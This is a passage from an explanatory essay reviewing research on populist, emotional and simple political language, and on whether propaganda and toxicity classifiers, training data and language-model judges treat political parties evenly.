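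On average, the populist arguments changed opinions about the policies no more than the plain ones did, but they were more persuasive among people who already liked the candidate and less persuasive among people who did not. They also reduced support for the candidates overall. Support fell sharply among participants who didn't hold populist views, but not among those with strong populist views.

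This fits the charge of polarization, since the same words drew some listeners closer and put others off. *The Polarizing Impact of News Coverage on Populist Attitudes in the Public* (Müller et al., 2017) found something similar outside the laboratory, among news audiences in four European countries. But the British experiment compared populist arguments with calm ones. A speech that attacked the other party just as fiercely, without mentioning an elite, might divide people as much or more. Researchers would have to compare those two kinds of speech before they could attribute the division to populism.

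The experiment also left out party labels, because voters' feelings about real parties would have swamped the effect of a few sentences. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, but the need for it also shows how small that effect is compared with party loyalty.

### Does it bring people to the polls?

Populist language could also help democracy by encouraging people to vote. Many earlier experiments could not measure this because they made participants choose between two candidates, while real voters can stay at home. *What populism is actually good for* (2026) describes an American experiment that added the option to abstain. Its 3,502 participants each considered eight pairs of fictional candidates for the House of Representatives.

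When at least one candidate in a pair used populist language, participants were 1.5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote. The increase was largest among people who already held populist views and whose preferred candidate used the language, and the researchers found no evidence that it discouraged anyone else. Policy had a much larger effect, as having at least one candidate who shared the participant's position raised the chance of voting by 27.4 points.

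*Populism and candidate support in the US* (2023) found that extreme policy positions affected support for candidates more than populist appeals did. The appeals had nearly the same effect on voters with populist views as on others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that populist language is especially persuasive to a particular group.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. *Do Populist Parties Increase Voter Turnout?* (Leininger and Meijers, 2021) covers more than 40 years of elections in 31 European democracies. Turnout was higher when populist parties already sat in parliament, but only in Eastern Europe. Populist parties may attract people who had given up on voting, or they may do well when an election is exciting for other reasons.

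Because the effects in these experiments are small, it is hard to argue that a populist line in one speech does serious damage, or that removing it would greatly reduce turnout. Small effects could add up if people encountered such language every day, which AI makes easier to arrange. But people also get used to repeated messages, so nobody can estimate the total effect by multiplying the effect of one message by the number of messages.

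### Populists and misinformation

A more specific charge is that populists spread falsehoods. They often describe the mainstream media as part of the corrupt elite, so they might plausibly rely on less trustworthy sources. *When Do Parties Lie?* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) tested this with 32 million tweets posted between 2017 and 2022 by 8,198 members of parliament in 26 countries.

They matched about 582,000 of the links in these tweets to ratings, mostly from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, of how factual each news source was. They then averaged the ratings for each of 177 parties and compared each average with expert ratings of how populist the party was and where it stood on economic policy.

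Populism and a right-wing position predicted unreliable links only in combination. Left-wing and right-wing parties that weren't populist shared sources of similar quality, but right-wing populist parties shared significantly less reliable sources than left-wing populist parties. Radical-right parties had the worst scores of any party family, although the difference from conservative parties was not statistically significant.

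Törnberg and Chueri suggest that right-wing populists attack the media as a cultural elite and have built their own outlets, while left-wing populists concentrate on banks and big business. This is plausible, but their study did not test it. Törnberg and Chueri also describe misinformation as a deliberate strategy to undermine institutions, but a collection of links cannot show intent, since a politician may share a bad source because he believes it.

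The measure has limits too. It rates the outlet, not the claim, so an accurate article from a poor source lowers a party's score, and a lie typed into a tweet has no effect. The researchers checked 250 articles by hand without seeing the ratings and found that most of those from low-rated outlets were misleading. Their data also include the pandemic, when false claims about health were unusually common. An earlier comparison of three countries found that left-wing populists also shared more unreliable sources than mainstream parties did, though the link was weaker than on the right.

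If the main result holds, a classifier that treated populist framing as a sign of misinformation would wrongly flag left-wing populists whose sources were no worse than anyone else's.

### Populists who win

Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser argue in *Populism in Europe and the Americas* (2012) that populism can be both a corrective and a threat to democracy. Populists can speak for people whom the main parties have neglected and force those parties to discuss issues they would rather avoid. They can also encourage the belief that a majority may override courts and minority rights. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser expect populists to help democracy mainly while in opposition and to endanger it most once they govern.

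The American movement that gave populism its name is a good example of populism as a corrective to democracy. In the 1890s, the People's Party accused railroads, bankers and politicians of robbing ordinary farmers and workers. In its 1892 platform, the party complained that injustice was dividing the country into "tramps and millionaires", a line that almost any classifier of populism would flag. The party also called for a graduated income tax and the direct election of senators, ideas that the major parties had resisted. In 1913, constitutional amendments allowed a federal income tax and gave voters the right to elect senators.

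Populists in power have a worse record on democracy than other elected governments. Kyle and Mounk (2018), in *The Populist Harm to Democracy*, studied 46 populist leaders and parties that governed 33 countries between 1990 and 2018. They found that 23 percent significantly damaged democratic institutions, compared with 6 percent of other democratically elected governments. Populists on both the left and the right did this damage. Houle and Kenny (2018), in *The Political and Economic Consequences of Populist Rule in Latin America*, also found that populist governments weakened legal and institutional checks on their power. They found no sign that these governments compensated by bringing more people into politics.

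These are serious findings, even though most of the populists in Kyle and Mounk's study did not do significant damage. However, Kyle and Mounk identified populists from academic writing, and scholars may be quicker to call a leader populist after he has attacked the courts, which would exaggerate the difference. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because a leader who claims to embody the people's will has an obvious excuse to override judges who rule against him.

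None of this shows that populist speech causes the damage. A government needs a large majority, a loyal party and weak courts to rewrite the constitution, and it can do so without populist language. Eisenhower used populist language in two-fifths of his 1952 speeches and then governed conventionally for eight years. To test for a causal link, researchers would need to compare leaders with similar power and policies but different rhetoric, and there are too few of them for a convincing test.

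Müller's definition suggests a narrower warning sign, which is a candidate's rejection of elections as the way to settle political arguments. A candidate does this when she says that no honest person could vote for her opponent and that she will not accept the result if he wins. If she says only that insiders closed the hospital to protect themselves, the insiders can answer the accusation. A classifier could look for the first kind of statement without penalising the second, and it would have to check calm speeches as well as angry ones.

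## Do emotional appeals and simple language mislead voters?

Many people who don't object to populism still distrust political speech that is emotional or very simple. They suspect that fear and anger stop voters thinking clearly, and that simple language hides things voters need to know. To test the first suspicion, researchers have to change the emotion in a message without changing its claims, which is hard with words alone.

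### Frightening and cheerful advertisements

*Striking a Responsive Chord* (Brader, 2005) avoided this problem by changing only the pictures and music in campaign advertisements. Brader ran two experiments in Massachusetts in the summer of 1998, when Democrats were about to choose between Scott Harshbarger and Patricia McGovern as their candidate for governor. The 286 participants thought the study was about television news. They watched part of a local news programme that included one of the advertisements, then answered questions about the news and the election.

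In the fear experiment, everyone heard a gloomy script about issues such as schools, crime and drugs, which included the line "A generation of young people is in danger" (quoted in Bownds, 2006, *Stoking the Voters' Passions*). Some participants heard the script without music, over plain pictures of towns and government buildings. Others heard it with tense, discordant music, over grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use. The enthusiasm experiment worked the same way, with an optimistic script, uplifting music and warm pictures of children.

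The table shows what changed when Brader added the emotional pictures and music. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Share of participants who... | Enthusiasm | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| definitely intended to vote | +29 points* | +8 points |
| kept the same preference | +16 points* | −8 points |
| moved to the candidate in the advertisement | −10 points | +26 points* |
| remembered a related news story | −13 points | +21 points* |

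Enthusiasm made people more eager to vote and more loyal to the candidate they already preferred. Fear made them easier to persuade, but also more likely to remember a news story about schools.

This fits the theory in George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen's *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000) that people rely on habits such as party loyalty when things are going well, and that anxiety interrupts those habits and makes people pay attention. Their evidence came from national election surveys, which can't show whether anxiety makes voters reconsider or voters become anxious because they are already turning against their party. Brader's randomized experiment supports the first explanation. In his model, among viewers who didn't see the frightening pictures, prior preferences accounted for 21 percent of the influences on their choices, and opinions of the candidates'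 character and handling of issues accounted for 46 percent. Among viewers who saw the pictures, the figures were 2 and 75 percent.

Brader concludes that emotional appeals can encourage behaviour that is good for democracy, but there is a less comfortable way to read his results. Each advertisement came in two versions, identical except that the candidates' names were swapped, and Brader counted viewers as persuaded if they moved to the candidate their version supported. The extra persuasion is therefore hard to explain by one candidate being better on crime. Brader also seems to have collected most opinions about the candidates after the advertisement had compared them, so some viewers may have been repeating what they had just heard. Each group had only about 60 people, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

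Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian also found evidence that anxiety doesn't always make better citizens. In an experiment they discuss in *Anxious Politics* (2015), people anxious about immigration were more drawn to threatening stories than calmer people were, and remembered and agreed with more of what they read. A resident frightened by the flood leaflet might look up the river's whole history or read only about the worst floods.

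### Emotion and false headlines

People who pay more attention can still believe false things. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions, then had them judge the accuracy of 20 headlines, half of them false. People with stronger feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, tended to believe the false headlines more, while their belief in the true ones hardly differed. Feeling scared had one of the strongest links to believing false headlines, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that anxiety makes people careful.

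The researchers then ran four experiments with 3,884 people to test whether emotion was the cause. They told some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason. In three of the experiments, a control group received neither instruction. On a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"), false headlines averaged about 2.2 in the control group and 2.3 in the emotion group. Martel and colleagues describe this as a 10 percent increase in belief, measured from the scale's minimum of 1. Most people in the emotion group still thought the false headlines were false. Telling people to rely on reason made no clear difference compared with telling them nothing.

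The effect did not appear in the fourth experiment, whose participants were more like the American public and may have followed the instruction less closely. Martel and colleagues also acknowledge that such a blunt instruction could have led people to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A bigger limitation for judging political style is that the experiments compared readers in different states of mind, not emotional and neutral versions of the same headline. A study of several countries by Ipsos (2025) comes a little closer to the question. It found that people's emotional responses to headlines can sway their first judgment of whether the headlines are true.

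### Do moral and emotional words spread further?

An emotional message could do more harm than a calm one by reaching more people, even if it is no more convincing. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words listed in both a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional ones, such as "hate". Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. At that rate, a tweet with three of them would get about 73 percent more retweets than a similar tweet with none. For gun control and climate change, the link was stronger among people who shared the tweeter's politics.

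Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result with the original data, but found the effect in only two of six other collections of tweets. One of those two effects disappeared after they controlled for features such as the number of followers. As a deliberately absurd test, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z, and found that tweets with more of these letters spread further in four of the six collections. In a very large and messy dataset, even a meaningless feature can pass the usual statistical tests.

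In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the 2017 analysis on 849,266 messages. They again found that messages with moral-emotional language were shared more, although the average effect across all available studies was smaller than 20 percent. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the best result. The finding doesn't show that the words caused the sharing, because a shocking event can make people write angrily and also give others a reason to pass on the news.

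Even if moral-emotional words were firmly linked to sharing, that wouldn't show that anyone had been misled. These analyses didn't measure whether the tweets were true, and the words that count as moral-emotional include "compassion" and "protest."

### Easy words and missing facts

Easy wording is much simpler to measure than missing causes or options. The best-known measure of wording, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

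Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

An official in the town with the flood wall might announce the town's plan to pay for the work by writing, "The municipality will finance construction of a replacement flood barrier by increasing residential property taxation for five years." This sentence has 18 words and 39 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 18 + 11.8 × (39 ÷ 18) − 15.59, or 17.0, which is postgraduate level.

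A plain version would be "The town will pay for a new flood wall by raising the tax on homes for five years." It also has 18 words, but only 19 syllables, which gives a grade of 3.9. Most ten-year-olds could read it, and it contains the same information.

Two small changes show what the formula misses.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official version | 18 | 39 | 17.0 | True and complete |
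| Plain version | 18 | 19 | 3.9 | True and complete |
| Plain version with "cutting" instead of "raising" | 18 | 19 | 3.9 | False |
| Official version that stops after "barrier" | 10 | 22 | 14.3 | True, but leaves out the tax |

Changing one word makes the plain sentence false but leaves its reading grade the same. The shortened official sentence hides the cost but still scores at university level. A classifier that used reading grade to find oversimplified messages would flag the honest plain sentence but not the evasive official one.

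Plain language doesn't guarantee understanding either. Johnson (2023), in *Explaining ballot questions in plain language*, describes tests of a voter guide in California in which voters also needed the right context to understand a ballot question. For the flood wall, that context might include what happens if the town votes no.

### Do voters learn more from plain language?

In *Simple politics for the people?*, Bischof and Senninger (2018) measured how difficult the language was in 175 German and Austrian party manifestos from 1945 to 2013. They used LIX, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with seven or more letters. Texts that score above 55 are very difficult, and the average manifesto scored 54.7.

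The paper includes extracts from the easiest and hardest manifestos to read. The easy one, from the Austrian People's Party in 1983, averages 9 words a sentence with 24 percent long words, for a readability score of about 33. The hard one, from Germany's Free Democrats in 1980, averages 35 words a sentence with 39 percent long words, for a score of about 74.

To check the formula, the researchers also scored some familiar texts. Franz Kafka's *The Trial* scored between "Cinderella" and Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*. The researchers point out that readers often find Kafka difficult because of his plots and their meaning, not his sentences.

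Manifestos with more populist words tended to use simpler language. In election surveys, voters' placements of parties on a left-right scale were also closer to experts' placements when the parties had simpler manifestos. We would expect the opposite if simple language misled people. But the study can't show that the wording was responsible. Most voters never read a manifesto, and a party that writes plainly may also be clearer in interviews and debates. Voters can also know roughly where a party stands without knowing what its promises would cost.

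*Can Simple Language Affect Voters' Political Knowledge and Their Beliefs About Politicians?* (Bischof and Senninger, 2025) gives stronger evidence. In large experiments in Germany, the researchers randomly varied how simply they worded political statements, and simpler wording increased participants' knowledge. Participants also used the wording to guess a politician's social background. Plain wording could therefore mislead people about the speaker even when every statement is true, for example by making a rich candidate seem to come from an ordinary family.

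Amsalem (2019), in *How informative and persuasive is simple elite communication?*, reached the opposite conclusion about knowledge. In two experiments, people learned less from simple rhetoric than from complex rhetoric, whatever the issue or the speaker's party. The studies may have simplified different things. A message can be called simple because it uses shorter words or because it leaves out some considerations, but only leaving out considerations gives people less to learn.

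Simple language doesn't reliably win votes. Amsalem found that it persuaded like-minded audiences but not polarized ones. In an experiment by Kittel, it had either no effect or a negative effect on vote choice.

### Who speaks simply?

Schoonvelde, Brosius and colleagues (2019), in *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, used the Flesch-Kincaid formula to measure the complexity of 381,609 speeches by politicians in parliament, at party congresses and in government. Speakers from culturally liberal parties used more complex language than speakers from culturally conservative parties. Whether a party was on the economic left or right made no consistent difference. In *New study of 381,000 political speeches*, an article about the study, Schoonvelde suggests that a conservative preference for order may lead to shorter, simpler language, but that explanation can't be tested with the speeches.

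Danish politicians in government used more complex language than those in opposition, according to research by Frederik Hjorth described in the University of Copenhagen's *When politicians gain power, their language becomes garbled* (2025). If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a rule against simple language would affect opposition parties more than governments, much as a rule against populist framing would affect outsiders more than incumbents.

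The setting can also change the result. *Keep it simple, stupid!* (Kittel and Silva, 2026) found that in parliament, far-right politicians spoke much like their colleagues, but on social media they simplified their language the most. Their simpler posts also gained the most extra engagement. A study of tweets alone would therefore find a much larger difference between the far right and other politicians than a study of parliamentary speeches alone.

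### Does style reveal falsehood?

Style could still be a useful warning sign if false messages sounded different from true ones. *The fingerprints of misinformation* (Carrasco-Farré, 2022) used 92,112 articles to compare factual news with six kinds of misinformation, including clickbait, conspiracy theories and junk science. On average, the misinformation was 3 percent easier to read and 15 percent less varied in vocabulary. It appealed to morality 37 percent more and relied on negative sentiment ten times as much.

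UC Riverside's *Searching for the Truth* (2026) recommends learning to recognise these features as a way to avoid misinformation. But a 3 percent difference in readability is far too small to identify a particular article as misinformation. The tenfold difference could also be small in absolute terms if the starting level is close to zero. The articles came from 194 websites sorted into categories, so some of the differences may reflect the sites' house style more than the falsehood of what they published.

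When most messages are true, a style can be a poor guide to whether a message is false, even if it is much more common in false messages. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry messages | 300 | 1,900 | 2,200 |
| Other messages | 200 | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| All messages | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Here 60 percent of the false messages are angry, compared with 20 percent of the true ones. But a classifier that flagged every angry message would flag 2,200 messages, and 1,900 of them (86 percent) would be true. It would also miss the 200 false messages that aren't angry.

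Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Before considering style, a message has a 5 percent chance of being false, or odds of 1 to 19. Anger is three times as common in false messages as in true ones, so the odds for an angry message are 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If anger were only 37 percent more common in false messages, the chance would be 6.7 percent, barely above the starting 5 percent. If half the messages on a website were false and anger were still three times as common in them, three out of four angry messages would be false. The same style can therefore be a good warning sign on a hoax site but a poor one in an ordinary campaign.

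Factual-sounding language is no more reliable as a sign of truth. *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches reveals a shift from evidence to intuition* (Segun Aroyehun and colleagues, 2025) examined speeches in Congress from 1879 to 2022 and found that language about evidence has declined relative to language about intuition since the mid-1970s. Over the same period, polarization and income inequality rose and Congress became less productive. The study measured how members talked and did not assess whether they were right.

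Jana Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared the language members of Congress used on Twitter with the quality of the news sources they linked to. More language about belief was associated with less reliable sources among Republicans, but not among Democrats. More language about facts was associated with better sources in both parties. A classifier trained on the Republican pattern and applied to everyone would misjudge Democrats who talk about their beliefs.

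### Teaching people to spot the techniques

Some psychologists would rather train people to recognize manipulation than train classifiers to detect it. They call this inoculation because people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique before they encounter it in real life. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks.

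In six experiments with 6,464 participants, people who watched a video became better at recognising the technique in social media posts. Two of the videos also ran as advertisements on YouTube, and viewers later answered a single test question. Among the 22,632 people in this study, the videos improved recognition by about 5 percent. The gain is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

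Critics such as the philosopher Dan Williams object that reliable sources use many of the same techniques as unreliable ones. Charities arouse pity, health campaigns arouse fear, and honest reporters sometimes blame a group that deserves it. The video on emotional language might make a resident equally wary of the accurate flood leaflet and the exaggerated one.

Defenders reply that a warning sign can be useful without being conclusive. This is reasonable if people respond to an emotional post by checking it. But if they disbelieve it instead, most of the messages they reject will be true, as with the classifier.

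Whether training has this effect is a separate dispute. Suppose that before training, people label 60 of 100 false stories and 20 of 100 true stories as false, and that afterwards they label 75 and 35 as false. They catch more falsehoods, but only because they have become more suspicious of all stories. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found roughly this pattern.

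Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) answered with a combined analysis of 33 inoculation experiments, covering about 37,000 people. Like the critics, they used a method that separates accuracy from general suspicion. Training made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them more suspicious overall. Some of the team had helped develop inoculation, so a similar result from independent researchers would be more convincing.

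These experiments provide less evidence about how people apply the lesson to politicians they like or dislike. The video on false dichotomies uses an example from *Star Wars*, which avoids offending either party. Viewers have to decide for themselves which real politicians do the same thing, and they may notice it sooner in the ones they already oppose.

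## Can a classifier of political style be neutral between parties?

People choose the texts a classifier learns from and decide which phrases in them count as propaganda. Their politics can influence both choices, so the classifier's assessments of political style are not necessarily fairer than a viewer's. Researchers also reuse each other's labelled texts, so a judgment that six people made in 2019 can affect how a language model writes in 2026.

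### Eighteen techniques

Lists of propaganda techniques go back to at least 1939, when the Institute for Propaganda Analysis described seven in a book on the speeches of Father Coughlin, an American priest with a large radio audience (*Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, 2025). Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues extended the list to 18 in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019). They wanted a program that could point to the offending phrases in a news article, which tells a reader more than a label for the whole article or its publisher.

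The table shows four of the techniques, with shortened definitions. The lines in the last column are invented.

| Technique | Definition | Example from the 2019 paper | Campaign line that also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications | "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" | "This budget is cruel to disabled children." |
| Flag-waving | Playing on strong national or group feeling to justify an idea | "entering this war will make us have a better future in our country" | "Americans don't leave veterans waiting two years for treatment." |
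| Slogans | A brief and striking phrase | "Make America great again!" | "Save our ER!" |
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" | "The board said in January that the ER was safe. Why believe it now?" |

None of the campaign lines is obviously unfair, and a challenger who couldn't question her opponent's readiness for office would have little to say. Da San Martino and colleagues studied news, where many readers expect reporters to avoid slogans and loaded words. The labels are harder to defend for campaign speeches. Even in news, a label can describe the words of someone quoted rather than the reporter's own. The annotators marked "BUILD THE WALL!" as a slogan in an article that quoted a tweet by Donald Trump.

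The researchers included only techniques that a labeller can recognise without looking anything up, so they left out card stacking, which means presenting only the evidence for one side. A polished article can therefore go unlabelled even if it omits every inconvenient fact, while a blunt one that includes them all may receive several labels.

### Where the examples came from

The corpus contains 451 articles, and 372 of them (82.5 percent) came from 13 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had classed as propagandistic. Da San Martino and colleagues don't give the outlets' political leanings, but the list tilts to the right and includes no prominent left-wing outlet. Freedom Outpost, a conservative site, supplied 133 articles. FrontPage Magazine supplied 56, and AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news sources, gives it its most conservative rating. The other outlets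 include VDARE, which campaigned against immigration, the libertarian site LewRockwell.com and *The Remnant*, a traditionalist Catholic newspaper.

This doesn't mean that every labelled phrase attacks Democrats. The researchers illustrate their definition of name-calling with "Republican congressweasels" and "Bush the Lesser".

The choice of outlets also rests on somebody's judgment. The University of Illinois Library's *Media Bias Fact Check* guide describes the site's method as a mix of objective measures and subjective analysis. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Freedom First Network*, a profile of an outlet outside the corpus, lists several faults that can make a source "questionable", and extreme bias alone is enough. According to Wikipedia's *Media Bias/Fact Check*, the Columbia Journalism Review called the ratings an amateur attempt.

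The 13 outlets may well deserve their ratings, but a program trained on this corpus learns from many examples of right-wing propaganda and few of left-wing propaganda. It could flag conservative phrases too readily, or it could catch conservative propaganda well and miss the left's. Labelling phrases instead of whole outlets reduces the first risk, because the program also learns from the unlabelled sentences, which make up most of the corpus. But Da San Martino and colleagues report no separate results for left-wing and right-wing texts, so the size of either problem is unknown.

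### How far did the labellers agree?

Two pairs of professional annotators each labelled about half of the articles. The researchers measured agreement within each pair using gamma, a strict measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. When agreement required marking the same phrase and giving it the same label, one pair scored 0.24 and the other 0.28.

The annotators seldom gave different labels to the same phrase. More often, one marked a phrase that the other had not. Each pair then met with a third person to settle the differences, and they kept 5,921 phrases that only one annotator had originally marked. The corpus has 7,485 labels, so most seem to have started as one person's opinion.

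Low agreement isn't evidence of political bias, since people also miss phrases because they are tired or the article is long. But Da San Martino and colleagues hired professionals partly because they had found in early trials that the average person couldn't set her own views aside and was unlikely to call a text propaganda if she agreed with it. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) also reports that both conservatives and liberals were worse at detecting bias in statements that matched their politics, and that the drop was larger for liberals. Professional training may help, but the account of the 2019 labelling doesn't mention the professionals' politics, so readers can't check for a political lean.

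People can still agree well on clear cases. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing propaganda*, mixed 48 articles from pro-Russian websites with 47 from mainstream French newspapers and hid the web addresses. Six annotators applied labels such as "exaggeration" and "propaganda" to the two groups at very different rates, and never called a mainstream article fake news. The annotators included the people who designed the experiment, which makes the result less convincing. The task was also easier than comparing two parties in an election, because some of the websites existed to deny war crimes or accuse Ukraine of committing them.

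### Training a model to avoid the techniques

Later projects have reused the 2019 labels. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) gives a model judge instructions that list 14 techniques and reuse "Bush the Lesser" as an example. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, still use the corpus as a benchmark. The fine-tuned model they treat as an upper bound averaged only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1 for finding the right phrases. For their own corpus of Indian news, they recruited annotators with different ideological stances, a precaution the 2019 paper doesn't describe.

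Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, used the labels to change how a model writes. They first trained two kinds of detector. One classifies whole articles as propaganda or not. The other checks each sentence for six of the 18 techniques, including loaded language, flag-waving and doubt. The researchers later dropped doubt because the detector's labels for it matched people's labels poorly.

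The article detector scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how much propaganda it finds with how often its flags are right. That score may overstate its accuracy, because about 72 percent of its propaganda examples came from the 2019 corpus and 96 percent of its other examples came from a second collection, so it could have learned partly to tell the two collections apart. Better evidence comes from 200 articles written by Meta's Llama 3.1, on which the detector agreed closely with three human annotators, though they belonged to the researchers' own group.

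When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 for propaganda, the detector flagged 77 percent of the results. It flagged 99 percent of the results from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that figure did not change when they added an instruction not to produce propaganda. They therefore fine-tuned Llama on pairs of articles that argued the same thesis, one written as propaganda and the other not. This training was almost entirely about style, since the model could keep the claim and change how it expressed it.

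The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on only the approved article in each pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both articles and trains the model to prefer the approved one. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines both kinds of training in a single round. The researchers then asked each trained model for propaganda on 250 new topics.

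| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Average techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77% | 24.1 |
| After DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| After SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| After ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people also read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing where they came from. One judged all 50 free of propaganda and the other judged 49 free of it, so the model had done more than learn to avoid the detector's trigger words.

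### What else might the training remove?

Some of the detectors' mistakes suggest an answer. Phrases such as "our state" triggered the flag-waving detector, which flagged a message from someone praying for their state after an earthquake. The fear detector did not reliably distinguish alarmist writing from a factual report that people were wondering about the next quake. The loaded-language detector flagged a line about sugar prices "languishing".

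One flag that Jose and colleagues count as correct is also open to dispute. The exaggeration detector flagged a sentence calling Pennsylvania's electoral map one of the most gerrymandered, meaning drawn to favour one party. The state's supreme court struck down its congressional map in 2018 for that reason, so many Democrats would call the sentence a plain description.

Many admired speeches also fit the definitions. In "I Have a Dream", Martin Luther King appeals to the promises of the country's founders, speaks of "the unspeakable horrors of police brutality" and says Alabama has "vicious racists". An annotator who followed the 2019 guidelines could mark these as flag-waving, loaded language and name-calling. A model trained to avoid all three might write a dry, bureaucratic civil rights speech.

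We don't know whether the trained Llama would do this. In the body of their paper, Jose and colleagues report only how the trained models responded to requests for propaganda, not whether they could still write a good campaign speech, eulogy or appeal for disaster relief. A simple test would be to ask the model for such texts before and after training, including speeches for both parties, and have each party's supporters say which versions they would be happy to use. If one party's speeches lost more force than the other's, the training would have unintentionally put that party at a disadvantage.

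### Labellers on the left and right

More detailed evidence about labellers' politics comes from research on toxic language, meaning hateful, abusive or offensive text, which differs from political style but is labelled the same way. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post.

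Conservatives tended to rate posts with anti-Black content as less racist. The correlation with political leaning was -0.44, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. But they found swearing more offensive than liberals did. In the second study, they also rated posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, as more offensive and more racist. One of the dialect posts in the first study was harmless advice about ending friendships.

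Neither liberals nor conservatives were stricter about everything, so a team of liberals and a team of conservatives would build classifiers that differed in what they flagged as well as how much. Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement without resolving it, and the average depends on who signs up to rate. In the larger group, 59 percent of the raters were liberal and 29 percent were conservative.

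In what they describe as a pilot study, Sap and colleagues also compared their raters' scores with those of Perspective API, a widely used commercial program for scoring toxicity. On anti-Black posts, the program's scores were slightly closer to the ratings of people who held more racist beliefs than to other people's, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This result is a reason not to assume that a technology company's classifier must share the politics of its staff.

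### Model judges with a party

A language model used as a judge belongs to no party, but it can imitate a party member. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models adopt short fictional identities and answer a political questionnaire. They picked the identities that produced the most extreme answers and had models with those identities judge whether posts were hateful.

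Overall accuracy hardly changed. One version of Qwen was right 80.8 percent of the time without an identity and 81.3 percent with one. The differences appeared on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. Human labellers had marked every post as hateful, so each one that a model let through was a miss. The table gives the results for the largest Llama model in the study.

| Target of the hateful post | Flagged by left-wing identities | Flagged by right-wing identities |
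|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |

The model was more likely to flag a post that targeted the side it was playing. The smallest Llama instead flagged more posts in its left-wing roles, whoever the target was. Two larger models from different companies both favored the side they were playing, which suggests that a more capable judge isn't automatically a fairer one. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have missed these patterns.

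A sensible company would not tell its moderation system to be an extremist, so these figures show only how far a judge can be pushed. Its politics without such instructions are hard to determine. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire, and they tended to agree most with left-wing parties. When eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, most of the models agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to predict how a judge will treat campaign speeches, and the company would have to test it on speeches instead.

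### Why would one party get more flags?

If a classifier flags one party's messages more often than the other's, the difference could come from how the parties speak, from the classifier's mistakes or from the definition it applies.

The parties may really speak differently. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse more than 400,000 American news programmes from 2013 to 2025. Fox News, which leans conservative, consistently used the most inflammatory and derogatory language, and the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC used the least. MSNBC and CNN, which lean liberal, were in between. Trained human raters supported the measurements, and four other models with different political leanings gave similar results on a random sample, so the gap probably isn't due to one model's bias. Television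 channels aren't parties, though, and their behaviour changes. MSNBC and CNN became more partisan under Republican presidents and more moderate under Democratic ones.

Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of the messages that use a technique and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that don't, whichever party wrote them. Even though it treats the parties alike, it will flag a larger share of messages from the party that uses the technique more often.

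| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages that use the technique | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged (10% of the rest) | 80 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 53% |

Both parties could complain about this classifier. Party A gets 41 percent more flags, but flags on Party B's messages are more likely to be wrong because a smaller share of those messages use the technique.

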